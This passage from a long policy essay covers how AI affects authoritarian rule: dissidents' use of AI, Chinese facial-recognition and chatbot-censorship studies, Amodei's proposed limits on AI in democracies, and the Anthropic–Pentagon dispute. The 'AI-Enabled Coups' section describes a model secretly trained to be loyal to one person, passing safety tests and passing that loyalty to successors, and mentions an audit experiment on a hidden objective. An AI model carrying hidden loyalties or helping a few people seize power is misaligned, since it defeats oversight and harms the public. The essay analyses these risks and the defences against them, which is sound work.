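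Starlink therefore came closer than any earlier technology to the unblockable channel Amodei wants, but so few people used it that it mostly helped inform people abroad. Future satellites that connect directly to ordinary phones could reach far more people, since the police can't confiscate every phone. A government can still jam the signal around a protest, as the writer Richard North (2025) implies when he argues that control of information begins with control of "the airwaves and handsets".

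Venezuela's government stayed in power even though news of its election defeat reached nearly everyone. After the presidential election of July 2024, opposition volunteers collected tally sheets from more than 80% of the voting machines and published them online. The sheets showed that Nicolás Maduro had lost by roughly two to one. Many Venezuelans protested, but the opposition lacked soldiers willing to change sides. The security forces arrested about 2,000 people, and Maduro began a new term in January 2025.

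### How dissidents have used AI so far

Nobody has yet documented an AI planning a campaign the way Popović would. Few cases of dissidents using AI are public, partly because dissidents have good reason to hide their tools, and most of those cases involve publishing.

In one of the best-known cases, about 20 Venezuelan news outlets began releasing bulletins read by two AI-generated presenters in August 2024, when reporters risked arrest for covering the disputed election. The presenters were called La Chama and El Pana, roughly "the girl" and "the buddy". People still did the reporting, but the presenters protected their identities.

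The Cuban news outlet elTOQUE, whose staff work largely from exile, uses software to calculate the peso's black-market value each day from thousands of online currency advertisements. Many Cubans rely on this figure because the official rate bears little relation to what people actually pay for currency. In late 2025 Cuban state media accused elTOQUE of waging economic war for the United States, which suggests the government took the outlet seriously.

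AI has also damaged the credibility of real evidence. Early in Iran's protests, a man sat down in a Tehran street in front of security forces on motorcycles. A bystander's blurry video of him was genuine, but many people shared an AI-sharpened version, and government supporters could point to its visible flaws and call the whole scene fake.

The most ambitious known attempt to start an uprising with AI apparently came from a foreign state. In October 2025 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described a network of more than 50 fake accounts on X that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. That June, while Israel was bombing Tehran's Evin Prison, the network posted what was probably an AI-generated video of the strike and called on people to go there and free the prisoners. Citizen Lab thought the most likely operator was an Israeli agency or its contractor. Few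 real users engaged with most of the posts.

These cases provide little evidence about powerful AI, which could do far more than read bulletins or fake a video. Some evidence suggests that conversation with AI persuades people better than ordinary media do. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. An AI might similarly weaken people's belief in a government's propaganda, or it might strengthen that belief.

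Popović's later career suggests what advice can achieve. In 2003 he co-founded CANVAS, a centre in Belgrade that has worked with activists from more than 50 countries. Movements in Georgia and Ukraine used Otpor's methods to help force out their governments in 2003 and 2004. Activists in Belarus and Azerbaijan received similar advice, but the same rulers or their families are still in power. Serbia in 2000 had an election the opposition could win, independent radio stations and police who mostly chose not to shoot. A superhuman AI adviser could help activists make better use of such conditions, but it couldn't create all of them.

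Dissidents also need access to the adviser. Anthropic and OpenAI don't officially offer their services in China, Russia or Iran, so people there need a VPN to use them and lose access during an internet blackout. A model whose weights they could download and run on a laptop would be much harder to block, but Anthropic keeps its weights secret, partly to protect the lead over China. Under the entente strategy, developers would guard their best models closely, which conflicts with the hope of giving every dissident access to one. Developers could release the weights of weaker models instead, as OpenAI did with GPT-OSS in 2025, but authoritarian governments could download those too.

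### The charge of foreign interference

Authoritarian governments often call their opponents foreign agents, and outside help makes the accusation easier to believe. Russia has required groups with foreign funding to register as foreign agents since 2012, and later extended the law to anyone it considers under foreign influence. Egypt convicted 43 employees of foreign-backed democracy groups in 2013. In January 2026 Iranian officials blamed the protests on the United States and Israel, and President Trump made the accusation more believable by publicly urging the protesters to take over their institutions.

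A government could easily make the same charge against an American AI. A dissident who took advice from Claude would be using a product from a company whose chief executive, The Decoder reported, wants democracies to undermine autocracies from within. The police could treat having Claude on a phone as evidence of treason. The accusation might also raise the thresholds of people who dislike the government but would never side with a foreign power.

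Accusing activists of serving a foreign power doesn't always work. The United States spent about $41 million on opposing Milošević in the year before he fell, including money for Otpor's stickers and spray paint. His government called Otpor's students traitors, little more than a year after NATO had bombed Serbia, but many Serbs joined them anyway because they could see that the activists were their neighbours' children. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who studied outside support for nonviolent campaigns, found that training activists before protests peaked tended to help more than other kinds of aid. This suggests that an AI adviser could help too, provided that local people lead the movement and decide what to do with its advice.

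A plan to spread freedom with AI also conflicts with the bargain offered to rival governments. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) supports both. Democracies would first offer China the benefits of AI in return for an end to aggression against its neighbours, and then use AI to defeat its censorship so that its people could push for democracy. A Chinese official who read this would conclude that accepting the first offer leads to the end of party rule.

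Amodei recognises part of the danger. He told Patel that committing to overthrow every authoritarian government would lead those governments to take destabilising action now, and he suggested that democracies could sell them cures for diseases while withholding chips and data centres. But he also hopes for AI that makes such governments "disintegrate from the inside". A rival government that believed him would demand, as part of any deal, that the coalition keep uncensored AI out of its territory. The coalition would then have to choose between reaching an agreement with that government and helping the people who oppose it.

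## How AI strengthens authoritarian rule

A government that wants to suppress its opponents needs people to watch them, judge who is dangerous and use force, and some of these people may refuse. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei argues that this limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, because people are only willing to be so inhumane. AI doing the same work would have no such limits unless its makers built them in. Anthropic gives the same reason for ranking Chinese leadership in AI among the greatest threats it foresees.

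### What the Stasi needed people for

Thorough surveillance used to take a lot of labour. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and 189,000 unofficial informers in a country of 16.4 million, or one for every 59 inhabitants. At that ratio, China would need about 24 million staff and informers.

Even this was not enough to prevent mass protest. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The Stasi had been reporting public discontent to party leaders for months, and thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen stood ready. But some militiamen had refused to turn out, and local officials, facing a much larger crowd than they expected, let the march go ahead. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

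AI can now do much of the Stasi's watching, some of its judging and very little of its enforcement:

| Task | How the Stasi and police did it | What AI can do in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading letters | About 2,200 staff checked roughly 90,000 a day | Read, translate and summarise all of them |
| Listening to calls | Staff recorded and typed them up | Transcribe and search them in most major languages |
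| Following people | Teams on foot and in cars | Recognise a known face across a network of cameras |
| Reporting on friends and colleagues | Informers | Search phones and online chats, but miss talk away from any device |
| Picking out future opponents | Case officers | Rank people by risk, with many errors |
| Making arrests and facing crowds | Police, guards and soldiers | Little without people |

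The first task now costs almost nothing. If each letter had 300 words and a cheap language model cost a dollar per million words, reading a day's mail would cost about $27.

*Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, an October 2026 article by Jason Lian, concentrates on the last row. According to the Journal of Democracy's summary, a regime that can watch people still needs henchmen to enforce its orders, and they can shirk, defect or disobey. *Law-Following AI* warns that governments may eventually have "AI henchmen", agents much more willing than human officials to carry out unlawful orders. Such agents could already do an official's computer work, such as freezing bank accounts or cancelling travel permits, but they could not have cleared protesters from the streets of Leipzig in 1989.

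### Amodei's four tools of autocracy

Amodei lists four uses of powerful AI that he thinks tend to favour autocracies, though he accepts that some also have legitimate uses in defending democracies:

- Fully autonomous weapons. Millions or billions of armed drones could defeat any army, or follow every citizen around.
- Surveillance. AI could break into computer systems, read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly.
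- Propaganda. A personal AI that knew someone for years could gradually shape all of their opinions.
- Strategic decisions. A "virtual Bismarck", named after the statesman who unified Germany, could advise a ruler on diplomacy, war and how best to use the other three tools.

He thinks China has the clearest path to this kind of rule, and that it may even be "the default outcome" there and in the autocracies that buy Chinese surveillance technology.

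Governments already use weaker forms of the second and third tools, and the evidence so far concerns surveillance and censorship. Only the first tool would free a ruler from depending on soldiers, and Amodei notes that the drones in Ukraine are not yet fully autonomous. The most frightening version of his argument therefore depends on weapons that nobody has built yet.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

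*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the most careful study of whether AI helps a government keep control. The four economists combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts, and records of the software that 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies registered. They compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, from one quarter to the next.

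Unrest led the police to buy AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is consistent with AI replacing some of the officers who watch the public.

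It is harder to tell whether the AI then reduced unrest. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protests. The economists avoided this problem by using the weather, which police purchases don't affect. On days when there was unrest somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder helped predict whether a given prefecture would have some too. The economists could then compare unrest under similar weather in places with more and less police AI.

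In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in weather that favoured unrest increased unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more police AI, the increase was about 0.69, a quarter less. A similar rise in the combined stock of AI and cameras cut the weather's effect by more than half. Cameras alone did not reduce this effect, and neither did AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought.

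The estimate for AI alone is not very precise, and in two of its four versions it narrowly misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. Prefectures also chose how much AI to buy, so some other feature of the heavy buyers could explain part of the result. The economists tested for past unrest and ambitious local leaders and found no sign that either did. The study counts events, so it does not measure anger among people who stay at home.

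The study's other main finding is that repression helped the companies. After a firm won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about 10 more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%. About half of these were for commercial customers. The firm also became three times as likely to start exporting. Access to government data probably explains much of this. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system covering at least 30 million people, far more faces than most companies could collect on their own. Firms without contracts did not seem to suffer.

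This complicates Altman's claim that democracies lead in AI because they leave people free to build it. In facial recognition, Chinese companies gained an advantage because their government wanted to watch its people. But Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason China is stable, or that its AI industry grew mainly because of repression.

### Who buys surveillance technology

The same four economists then studied who buys surveillance AI from abroad in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025). They identified 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, mostly from company announcements and news reports. China was the seller in 250 of them and the United States in 215. American sales went mainly to established democracies, while China's were split almost evenly between established democracies and a second group of autocracies and weak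 democracies. Surveillance AI was the only advanced technology that China sold to this second group more often than its trade in other advanced technologies would suggest.

The timing of the purchases suggests that these governments wanted the technology to control unrest. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest made an autocracy or weak democracy 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in the same year. Unrest did not have this effect in established democracies, and it did not increase purchases from the United States. Elections also became less free and fair in the countries that bought most during unrest. The economists think the purchases and the decline in elections both probably came from rulers tightening their control, so they don't blame the technology for the decline.

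They also report that of the 21 countries that bought more than the median amount of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, only one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. The difference would disappear if two of those five had bought more than the median.

The coalition Amodei wants would have to control its own companies as well as China's. Germany came second to China in "smart city" systems, with 124 deals. Some autocracies and weak democracies bought American surveillance AI during unrest, and their elections seem to have deteriorated too, though the evidence for this is weaker. Of the 23 American companies in the data, only three had announced a policy against such sales.

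### Language models as censors

Governments can use facial recognition to locate people and language models to censor what they read and write. *The party’s AI* (2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, tested Chinese models and examined procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements. It found that the Chinese government uses language models to automate censorship and tries to suppress dissent before it spreads. The government has also created a market in which private companies compete to build better censorship tools. According to Law's *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), censorship in China spans the public and private domains, so the companies that run chatbots and social media have to do much of the censoring themselves.

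China's rules for chatbots show how AI can strengthen authoritarian rule. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a developer must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked in a test. In a study published in early 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models political questions about China. DeepSeek refused 36% of them, while OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate.

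When a chatbot refuses to answer, the user can at least infer that the subject is sensitive. State media can influence a model less visibly, because developers train models on huge collections of web pages, and many Chinese pages repeat official text. Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues found a good deal of this text in a widely used training collection. When they trained an open model on more of it, the model's answers became more favourable to the Chinese government. Commercial chatbots also gave more favourable answers about China when asked in Chinese than in English. The uncensored American chatbots that Amodei hopes to get past the censors may therefore already repeat some of what the Chinese government wants people to believe.

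Governments also use AI to harass critics abroad. In October 2025 OpenAI banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT for help with a proposal to track the movements of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that someone linked to Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to keep a record of a campaign against dissidents overseas. In one case, operators posed as American immigration officials to frighten a critic. The campaign used thousands of fake accounts and still relied on hundreds of human operators. Other governments are also building AI into their systems of control, including those of Russia, Iran, North Korea, Turkey and Belarus, according to The Insider.

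### Whether AI misleads dictators

Some political scientists expect AI to mislead dictators as much as it helps them. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) starts from an old weakness of authoritarian rule: rulers who punish criticism don't hear about their mistakes. During China's Great Leap Forward, officials reported record harvests that did not exist, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. AI trained on false reports would repeat them, and a ruler might trust it more than an official because it looks objective. Democracies also have biased algorithms, but people harmed by them can protest and seek redress.

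One of the three later pointed to a test of this idea in Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023). Eddie Yang had independently reached a similar argument and examined it with an experiment and data on Chinese censorship. People who fear punishment avoid saying what they think, which leaves a censorship model with less to learn from. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Yang found that such models became less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increased. They did worst in a crisis, when people suddenly speak openly and the government most needs the models to work. More data of the same kind did not easily fix this, though text from freer countries could help.

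Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, add a problem of arithmetic. Dissidents are rare, so even an accurate system mostly flags innocent people. They imagine a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 others. They conclude that no amount of computing power can change this, but a more accurate system would change it a great deal:

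| Accuracy | Innocent people flagged | Share of those flagged who are real threats |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 9% |

Police could investigate 100 people much more easily than 10,000, and AI could do much of the initial checking. But AI may never be accurate enough to narrow the list that far, because people who know they are being monitored learn to hide. They use code words, leave their phones at home or, as in China in November 2022, hold up blank sheets of paper.

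Local officials can misuse the system too. During the pandemic, Chinese cities used a coloured code on people's phones to decide who could travel. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them protesting about their frozen savings. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that abuses like this added to the anger behind that November's protests. The government dropped most of its pandemic controls after the protests, but it also detained some of the protesters.

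These objections are strongest against the idea of a government that knows what everyone thinks, but a ruler can stay in power without knowing that. In Granovetter's square of 100 people, the protest depended on the few who were willing to go first. Such people have often protested before, so the police may have their photographs. Anastasopoulos and Lian agree that AI works well for recognising people the state already knows. AI can therefore prevent many protests even if it is poor at finding hidden opponents, which may be why police AI reduced unrest in Chinese prefectures despite the problem Yang describes. Many people will also stay at home out of fear if they think the cameras see everything, even if the cameras work badly.

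Surveillance of this kind is weakest when a large part of the population is no longer afraid. Iran installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but many women kept breaking it, and the cameras didn't prevent the enormous protests of January 2026. To put them down, the government still needed thousands of men willing to shoot, and those men killed perhaps more than 30,000 people.

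Bad information also doesn't necessarily bring a government down. The Chinese Communist Party survived the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models how repression and bad decisions feed each other. A dictator who represses more has more to lose, so he chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones and makes more mistakes, which can include wars. If AI gives rulers false confidence, a coalition of democracies might face a rival that is secure at home but misjudges its chances abroad, which is worse for the coalition than a well-informed rival.

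In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) reject the common assumption that AI gives autocracies a one-sided advantage. They are right that the advantage has limits, but on present evidence AI has helped governments prevent protests more than it has helped people overthrow governments.

### What entrenchment means for the developers' plan

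If AI makes authoritarian governments harder to overthrow, democracies have a stronger reason to keep it from them, but Amodei's hope that such governments will weaken from within becomes less realistic.

Amodei recognizes the danger but doesn't fully address what it means for his own plan. In the January essay he writes that even if several powers with advanced AI held one another in check, each could repress its own people and would be very hard to overthrow, because those people would have no powerful AI to defend themselves. He doesn't explain how democratic intelligence services could weaken such a state from within if it can automatically list its opponents. The protective AI he described to Patel a month later would help only where governments couldn't ban it. Otherwise he relies on the coalition to contain autocracies and "limit their AI totalitarian abuses".

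Anthropic largely avoids the difficulty in its May 2026 paper. It argues that a lead would help democracies get favourable terms from authoritarian states, which doesn't require those states to collapse.

Denying chips to these governments would also do little about the surveillance they already have. The police systems in the AI-tocracy study date from before 2021, and even reading everyone's conversations might not take many chips. Suppose the Chinese police recorded 10,000 words a day from each of the country's 1.4 billion people. A small language model with 10 billion parameters needs about 20 billion operations to read one token (a word or part of a word). At the speeds used earlier for training, about 12,000 H100 chips could process all of it, roughly a quarter of the number in the alleged Supermicro smuggling case. A frontier model that needed 100 times as many operations per token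 would take more than a million chips. Export controls could therefore keep China from reading everyone's conversations with its best models, but not with small ones.

If AI helps China's rulers stay in power, it also makes Amodei's bargain harder to reach. The better it works, the more they would lose by accepting his terms, and the less they would have to fear from their own people if they refused.

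## What limits the leading states would accept

AI that keeps an authoritarian government in power could do the same for an elected one. To prevent this, Amodei proposes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracies should use AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He compares well-armed democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can turn against it.

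He applies the rule to the four tools that worry him most in the hands of autocrats. He rejects domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as "entirely illegitimate". Fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy are harder cases, because a democracy under attack may need both. He asks for extreme care with these, and perhaps oversight by branches of government other than the executive. His main fear is that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

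Amodei's rule that democracies should not use AI in ways that make them more like their enemies is too vague to settle many cases. Any good weapon makes a democracy's army more like its enemy's, and he wants democracies to have good weapons. In practice, he seems to object to governments using AI against their own people and to control of AI by too few people.

### The proposals of June 2026

Amodei made the limits more specific in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, with four ideas for American law.

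The first is to make autonomous weapons, and especially the systems that coordinate them, subject to courts, legislation and senior officers. A legal panel or a court could hold an off switch, or developers could train the weapons to seek out and obey legitimate oversight. But judges take hours or days, while a drone attack may last minutes, and enemies would try to hack the switch. A weapon trained to obey legitimate authority would be least reliable in a constitutional crisis, when two people may both claim to be the lawful commander.

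The second limit is a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the country. American law already restricts what the army can do at home, and Amodei would extend the ban to the police.

The third is to close the "data broker loophole". Government agencies can buy personal data that Americans have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk. Amodei thinks AI makes this far more dangerous, because it can work out intimate details of someone's life from scattered records.

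The fourth is a right to AI advice. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have access to AI at least as capable as whatever the government may use in that case. Amodei suggests basing this partly on the right to a lawyer. But if a tax office ran a thousand copies of a model on one case for a week, a shopkeeper with a single copy of the same model would still be at a disadvantage.

Amodei offers these limits as ideas to consider. Alongside the essay, Anthropic published a legislative proposal on model testing and a policy framework on job losses, and promised substantial financial backing for both. It published nothing similar on civil liberties. The United States would not meet the standard Amodei sets for members of his proposed coalition until Congress closes the data broker loophole.

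### What Altman and Aschenbrenner offer

Altman's 2024 Washington Post article, *Who will control the future of AI?*, mentions governments spying on their citizens only as something authoritarian regimes would do. None of his four demands limits what the American government may do with AI at home.

OpenAI has since added limits in its 2026 principles for national security partnerships, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, decisions about force or people's rights without appropriate human judgment, and any use that evades the law or oversight. But the company defines the surveillance it opposes partly as "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, so it might accept a programme that Congress had authorised with some restrictions. OpenAI reasons that nobody elected it and that accountable governments should make such choices. It promises to point out gaps in the law and help courts, auditors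 and legislators understand the technology. In 2025 it had called close partnership with the US government the best way to advance democratic AI. Tech Policy Press's *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"* questioned whether that could be true while democracy was faltering in the United States.

Aschenbrenner worries more about companies than about the government. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that the head of a private company with superintelligence might be able to "literally coup the US government". He would put the technology under the state, where he says the constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained power. He says the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed at their first test, probably meaning November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and had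 to take him back within days.

Aschenbrenner's argument has a gap. Generals can refuse an illegal order because the army needs them and their soldiers to carry it out, but he expects superintelligence to make today's armed forces obsolete. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, though he concedes that hardly anyone has figured out how the checks on the project would work.

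### Four hard cases

**Recording public conversation.** Amodei thinks the US government could probably record everything people say in public without violating the constitution. Until recently, nobody could have sorted through so much speech. At the rates used earlier for China, about 3,000 H100 chips could process 10,000 words a day from every American, so microphones and transcription would probably cost more than the chips. AI could then estimate the loyalties of most citizens. Such a system would clearly break Amodei's rule, and he would support new laws or even a constitutional amendment against it. It is less clear how the rule applies to a smaller system, such as microphones in one railway station after a bomb threat. A real attack would probably create pressure for such systems. Amodei warns that an overreaction to AI-assisted bioterrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance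 state.

**Buying location data.** In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past movements from a phone company. Since then, agencies have bought similar data without warrants from brokers, who gather it from phone apps. Democracies can evidently do this for years without becoming autocracies, so the rule alone doesn't clearly allow or forbid it. But AI could use the same data to list everyone who visited a mosque, a union office and a protest in the same month. Amodei's third proposal would ban bulk purchases.

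Since March 2026, OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon has prohibited "deliberate" surveillance of Americans, including through bought data. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* argues that the word "deliberate" could greatly weaken the ban, since an agency may collect Americans' data incidentally in a large dataset. The EFF, a digital rights group, objects that the contract ties the limit to "applicable laws", which the government interprets in its own favour.

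In June 2025 the US border agency flew Predator drones over protests in Los Angeles. The drones were unarmed and had human pilots, so Amodei's ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied. But a camera drone that identified everyone in a crowd might discourage protest more than an armed one that politicians didn't dare use. His ban on mass surveillance would cover the camera drone only if identifying a crowd of, say, 10,000 people counts as mass surveillance. OpenAI's principles forbid using AI to retaliate against people for exercising their rights, but they don't clearly forbid using it to identify protesters.

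**Covert influence abroad.** Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used fake social media accounts during the pandemic to discredit China's vaccine in the Philippines. AI could run such a campaign in every language at once. Democracies accuse Russia and China of secretly deceiving foreigners, so the rule seems to forbid such campaigns. But Amodei also wants intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within, and he doesn't say which methods they may use. OpenAI's principles don't rule out intelligence operations as a category. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026), an OpenAI official said the company's Pentagon contract does not cover work under Title 50, the part of US law that generally governs covert action.

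Limits on using AI at home are easier to settle than limits on using it abroad. All four of Amodei's June proposals protect people inside the United States. He hopes an international taboo will protect everyone else, and he would treat some large-scale surveillance, propaganda and offensive use of autonomous weapons as crimes against humanity. He admits that the political mood has turned against such international norms.

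### How a few people could seize a democracy

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many hesitated to use force, legislators got inside and voted the decree down, and Yoon gave up within about six hours.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection. Seizing power today requires the cooperation of many people. If a coup needs everyone in a group to cooperate, and each person independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that it gets full cooperation is about 0.003% with 100 people, 35% with ten and 73% with three. Real people watch one another before deciding, so their choices aren't independent, but a plot that needs fewer people is still easier to carry out.

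The paper describes three routes to a coup. First, a head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person. Second, someone inside an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to them. The model could pass safety tests, the military could deploy it, and it could act on that loyalty later. If AI systems build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Third, a few executives or officials could keep the best AI for hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy to themselves, and use it to gather power until nobody could stop them.

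Davidson and colleagues recommend setting rules that stop AI from helping with a coup, auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the strongest systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. There is some evidence that audits can work. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not.

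Some of these protections conflict with keeping the lead over China. Everyone who can inspect a model helps to prevent its misuse but could also leak its secrets. Aschenbrenner wants the leading companies to merge into one national effort, which would make better use of their chips but leave the government with a single supplier.

A coup of this kind isn't possible yet. No country has robots that could hold a capital city. Several American companies also have models of similar strength, so exclusive access would be hard to keep. AI that refuses unlawful orders could be a stronger check on a coup than soldiers, who can be frightened or bribed, but this depends on who trains it and whether anyone else can verify the training.

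### The power of the companies

Amodei ranks AI companies fourth among the actors that worry him, which he calls "somewhat awkward" for someone who runs one. They control large data centres, understand the models best and in some cases reach hundreds of millions of people every day. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so building most tools of repression would be illegal for them, or at least very suspicious. But they could use their own products to change their users' opinions.

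Wealth is another source of power. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was worth about 2% of American GDP, or about $600 billion today. Amodei wrote in January that Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion. Amodei can imagine personal fortunes in the trillions. He argues that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for ordinary people. If AI did their work, they could no longer pressure a government by striking, and a few rich people could control government policy.

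He wants companies to limit this power by promising publicly not to build or stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products for propaganda. He also recommends more separation of power within companies. His example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. No serious conflict between the trust and Anthropic's investors has yet become public, so it's hard to know how well the trust would work.

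Amodei wants companies and the government to check each other, which they can do only while they are willing to disagree. US economic growth now depends heavily on technology companies' data centres, and he complains that these companies have become reluctant to criticise the US government. Anthropic, however, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for some purposes, and suffered considerable harm as a result.

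### How democracy indices rate the United States

Three organisations that rate democracies lowered their ratings of the United States in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy*.

| Index | Scale | 2015 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index | 0 to 1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Freedom House | 0 to 100 | 90 | 84 | 81 |
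| Economist Intelligence Unit | 0 to 10 | 8.05 | 7.85 | 7.65 |

V-Dem, a research institute based in Sweden that surveys experts on each country, calls this by far the largest one-year drop for the United States since 1789. It ranks the United States 51st of 179 countries, below every other member of the G7, and now classes it as an "electoral democracy" instead of a "liberal democracy". The uncertainty range for its 2025 estimate is 0.51 to 0.62, and even the top of that range is far below the 2024 score.

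On a common scale of 100, V-Dem's index fell 18 points, Freedom House's fell 3 and the Economist Intelligence Unit's fell 2. Freedom House still calls the country free. Some political scientists distrust all such ratings because they depend on experts' opinions, which may have become gloomier in general.

V-Dem's experts saw the largest declines in the rule of law, civil liberties, freedom of expression and limits on the executive. According to Pew, V-Dem's measures of how far Congress and the courts constrain the president are at their lowest in more than 100 years. V-Dem has not lowered its scores for the quality of American elections, because it assesses them only in election years. Its director, Staffan Lindberg, called the November 2026 midterm elections "a critical test", and V-Dem has not yet published its scores for them.

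### Whether the leader is a safe holder

On these ratings, the United States is still far more democratic than China, which scores below 0.1 on V-Dem's index. Americans can sue their government, publish criticism of it and vote it out. But the case for democratic leadership in AI depends heavily on courts and a legislature that can stop a president, and V-Dem thinks these institutions have weakened most.

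Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* rejects the premise on other grounds. It argues that other countries should care whether a state is aggressive, not whether it is autocratic, and that the United States has by far the worse record of aggression. Its examples include the invasion of Vietnam, the capture of Venezuela's president and the threats to take Greenland. It also accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive preparations look like aggression to another.

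The magazine is right that a country can be free at home and dangerous abroad, and Amodei's domestic proposals do little about that. But the magazine is too generous to China, which threatens Taiwan and has fought Indian soldiers on their disputed border. China has also had much less power to intervene around the world than the United States, so its past restraint is weak evidence of how it would behave with a decisive lead in AI.

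Supporters of democratic leadership don't need to believe that the United States is virtuous. Amodei says he sees no way to resist AI-armed autocracies except to arm democracies. OpenAI argues that governments need access to powerful AI to learn how to regulate it, and that denying it to democracies would shift power towards states with fewer commitments to human rights. These are good reasons to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but they don't show that either country could safely hold a permanent advantage.

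The longer a democracy keeps its lead, the more likely it is to become an autocracy while still ahead. If the chance of that is 1% each year, the chance over 30 years is about 26%. At 2% a year, it is about 45%. An "eternal 1991" would expose the rest of the world to that risk indefinitely, with no rival strong enough to resist if the leading state became an autocracy.

The safeguards therefore need to be in place before the lead becomes decisive. A president who already had a loyal drone army and a list of opponents would have little reason to let a court have the power to shut that army down. Citizens would face the same commitment problem that China faces under Amodei's bargain, because they would have to trust a promise they could no longer enforce.

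## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as a test

Amodei wants companies and the government to check each other. In February 2026 his own company, Anthropic, tried to check the government by refusing to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for two purposes. The government responded by shutting Anthropic out of military work, and two federal courts have since disagreed about whether that was legal.

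### From a contract to a ban

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms of use for the Pentagon were looser than the commercial ones. They allowed the department to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

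The Pentagon at first saw no security risk in these terms. It cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received agreements with the same maximum value.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include similar wording, while Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael continued to exchange drafts.

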